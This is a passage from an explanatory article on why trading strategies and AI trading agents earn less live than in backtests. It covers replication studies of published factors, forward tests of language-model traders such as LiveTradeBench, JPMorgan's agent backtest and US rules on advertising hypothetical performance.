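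Published stock predictors held up better. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) rebuilt 97 of them as portfolios that buy stocks with high predicted returns and sell short those with low ones. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original sample, which averaged 27 years. The estimated return was 0.15 percentage points lower after the sample ended and 0.34 points lower after publication, which are the falls of 26% and 58% that Deep, Deep and Lamptey cite. The true falls may be larger, because 12 of the 97 predictors had weak results even when rebuilt over the original dates.

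### Why returns fall

A disappointing live record can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | When the fall appears | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of lucky results | As soon as the agent trades on new prices | Compare strategies that had few trials with those that had many |
| Trading costs missing from the backtest | From the first live trade | Rerun the live dates in the simulator with the fees and spreads actually paid |
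| Market impact | As orders grow | Compare small and large orders in the same asset |
| Competition | After others discover the pattern | Compare assets that are cheap to trade with expensive ones |

A simulator can help separate the reasons an agent earns less in live trading than in its backtest. Suppose an agent gained 12% a year in its backtest and 2% in its first live year. The designer reruns the unchanged agent over the live year with the original assumptions, and it gains 5%. The three-point gap between 5% and 2% comes from costs and market impact that the original assumptions missed. The other seven points come from selection, competition, a change in the market or bad luck, and one year is too short to tell these apart.

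Küçükoğlu (2026) points out in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?* that an agent may detect a real pattern that is too small to cover the cost of trading on it. Market impact also limits how much money a profitable agent can manage. If an agent's expected return on each order is 0.20% before market impact, and every $1 million ordered moves the price against it by 0.04%, a $2.5 million order earns $2,500 and a $5 million order earns nothing. A backtest that assumes no impact would show a $10,000 profit on the larger order.

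McLean and Pontiff measure returns before and after publication, which helps separate the effect of selection from that of competition. The 26% fall before publication is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders may have learned of the predictor from early drafts. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. Trading volume and short selling in the relevant stocks rose after publication, and returns stayed higher where trading against the pattern was costly or risky, which supports this explanation.

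The relative effects of overfitting and competition may differ for newer strategies. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the loss of Sharpe ratio grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication. More competition or more overfitting could explain that trend. The study's other important variables relate directly to overfitting.

A trading agent can lose its advantage to competition even if nobody publishes its method, because other designers train similar networks on the same prices. Reversals like those Bailey and colleagues call compensation effects could reduce its returns further.

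### Do most published patterns hold up?

Harvey and colleagues conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false." Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from 153 factors in 93 countries. They report a replication rate of 82.4%, counting a factor as replicated if its average return is statistically significant. This rate depends on several choices, and they report the effect of each.

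| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang | 35% |
| New US data and methods | 55.6% |
| Leaving out factors that were never significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Measuring returns after allowing for exposure to the market | 82.4% |
| Adding a standard correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
| Using a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |
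| Extending the Bayesian model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

The largest jump after the first step comes from how they measure returns. Adjusting for market exposure is sensible for testing whether a factor adds anything to an index fund, but a significant adjusted return is not the same as a profit after trading costs.

The two sides differ most over the many factors that researchers have tried. Harvey and colleagues see each one as another chance for a lucky result. They doubt that Bayesian methods can correct for this, because nobody observes the factors that researchers tried and dropped. Jensen and colleagues reply that most factors are variations on 13 themes, so a good result for one supports others in the same theme. When they chose their starting assumptions to allow for unpublished failures, the share of factors that replicated fell only to between 79.8% and 81.5%. Two of the three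 researchers work at AQR, an investment firm with a commercial interest in the answer, which the paper discloses.

The case that most of these factors are real seems stronger, because it includes evidence from other countries and later years. The disagreement is also partly about wording, since a factor that misses a hurdle of 3.0 is unproven rather than false.

Jensen and colleagues also argue that a fall in returns after publication is normal. Anyone who starts out expecting no profit should settle on an estimate between zero and the observed return. For Sharpe ratios, suppose the true ratios of all candidates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate after y years of data is then

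observed ratio × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/y)

An observed ratio of 1 implies a true ratio of about 0.20 after a one-year backtest, 0.56 after five years and 0.71 after ten. After a five-year backtest, we should therefore expect a strategy's ratio to fall by 44%, even without backtest errors or competition. Actual factor returns fell somewhat more than Jensen and colleagues' model predicts, so data mining and competition may both have contributed.

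The 82.4% figure does not apply to trading agents. A typical factor is based on decades of returns from thousands of stocks, and researchers in many countries have checked it. An agent usually has a few years of prices, hundreds of possible configurations and no related strategies to support it.

### Testing a frozen agent on new prices

Harvey and colleagues point out that data held back from training are not truly out-of-sample, because the researcher can already see them. A true out-of-sample test needs prices that did not yet exist when the agent was designed. In a frozen-agent forward test, the designer saves the agent's weights, inputs and trading rules, publishes a dated record of them, and runs the agent unchanged on new prices as they arrive. If the agent is meant to retrain every month, the designer freezes the retraining procedure instead.

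This removes most leaks and all tuning on the test period. Selection can still bias the result if the designer freezes 50 agents and later reports only the best, or stops the test when the result looks good. The dated record should therefore list every agent and the test's end date.

Telling good agents from bad ones with a forward test also takes a long time. Suppose the agent with a 46% chance of skill runs for another year, and skill again means a true Sharpe ratio of 1. It has an 84% chance of beating cash if it has skill and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A winning year raises the chance of skill only to 59%, while a losing year lowers it to 21%.

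Most forward tests use paper trading, in which the agent places imaginary orders at real current prices. A trial with real money can also reveal costs and market impact. Even a small trial shows whether orders are filled at the expected prices, though it gives little evidence of how the market would respond to large orders.

### Twenty-one language models for fifty days

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) reports one of the larger forward tests. From 18 August to 24 October 2025, 21 language models each managed two imaginary accounts. One held 15 large US stocks and cash, and the other bet on events through the prediction market Polymarket. The simulation assumed that trades did not move prices, and its equations deducted no trading costs.

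All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns of 1.8% to 6.3% and annualized Sharpe ratios of 0.60 to 2.64. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 50 trading days has a standard error of about 2.2, so even the best result is little more than one standard error above zero.

The differences between models are just as hard to interpret. Their ratios had a standard deviation of 0.63, which chance alone would produce if the correlation between the accounts' returns were about 0.92. A correlation that high is plausible because the accounts could only buy the same 15 stocks. The main results also don't compare the models with an equal-weighted portfolio of those stocks.

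On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, including GPT-4.1, which had the best stock result but lost 34% here. The models' ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, and Yu and colleagues conclude that success in one market does not carry over to another. They also found almost no relationship between a model's stock returns and its rating on a popular chatbot leaderboard. Both findings would also appear if most of the differences in returns were due to luck, because a model that is lucky in one test is no more likely to do well in another.

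Yu and colleagues tried to rule out random trading by delaying each model's decisions. If the decisions respond usefully to news, acting on them several days late should reduce returns. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, so the test provides no evidence that the models timed their stock trades well.

Such a test is hard to repeat. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that live results come from a single period that nobody can rerun, and that language models may trade very differently from run to run even with settings meant to remove randomness. Bencsik and colleagues found a similar problem with agents that build forecasting models. On seven of their ten prompts, the choice of language model explained less than half of the variation between runs. Running several copies at once would average out this variation, but they would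 all still face the same market.

Short trials reveal more about how an agent behaves than about its future returns. *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five language models in paper trading for about 30 days in April and May 2026. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated over so short a period has a standard error of about 3.5. Besides returns, the study scored how well the agents used tools and memory and whether they kept to their rules. Rule-keeping scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 out of 1. An agent makes many decisions in a month, so a trial can show that it often breaks trading limits long before it can show that it is profitable.

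### JPMorgan's allocation agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists reported a backtest of eight AI agents that move money between stocks and bonds. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), all eight beat the bank's own rules-based model and the traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. A Chinese news report, 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026), adds that the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic and sorted markets into four regimes by growth and inflation. Over 20 simulated years, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio, with lower volatility.

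Leakage is the most serious problem, because the language models' pretraining text probably covers most of those 20 years, including the 2008 crisis and the 2020 crash. Shaw (2026) reports in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. If memory made an unskilled agent as likely to pass the backtest as a skilled one, the multiplier in Bayes' rule is 1, and passing does not change the probability that the agent is skilled.

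The extra return is also small compared with its likely error. If the gap between the agent's yearly return and the portfolio's has a standard deviation of 4 points, its average over 20 years has a standard error of 0.9 points. The best of eight independent agents with no skill would then appear to beat the portfolio by about 1.3 points a year. The eight agents were surely not independent, which lowers that figure but also makes their eight successes much weaker evidence than successes in eight separate tests.

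The lower volatility is easier to believe, because 20 years of data measure volatility far more precisely than average returns. But it may not reflect skill, since an agent that kept a smaller share of its portfolio in stocks on average would also have had lower volatility. A fair benchmark would therefore hold the same average share of stocks as the agent.

A forward test would take too long to confirm the advantage. With the same 4-point variation, an extra 0.7 points a year would take about 130 years to reach two standard errors above zero. It would be quicker to check whether the agents relied on memory, by rerunning the backtest with dates disguised or with language models whose training text ended before the test period.

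JPMorgan's strategists themselves said the results did not prove that AI can consistently beat the market, and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent." According to another Chinese report, 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？*, they also acknowledged the risk that many institutions would use similar AI models and end up with similar positions. That would increase competition for the same trades, and a backtest in which only one agent trades can't show the effect of that competition.

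### US rules on hypothetical performance

Under the marketing rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in December 2020, investment advisers may advertise backtests and other hypothetical performance only if they have policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the intended audience. They must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations.

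In August 2023, the SEC brought its first case under the rule, against the investment firm Titan. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that the strategy's first three weeks of performance would continue for a year. The firm agreed to pay more than $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

For futures, a separate Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule requires hypothetical results to carry a warning that they benefit from hindsight and do not represent actual trading. Neither rule specifically requires a firm to disclose how many strategies it tried, although leaving this out could breach the general bans on misleading statements.
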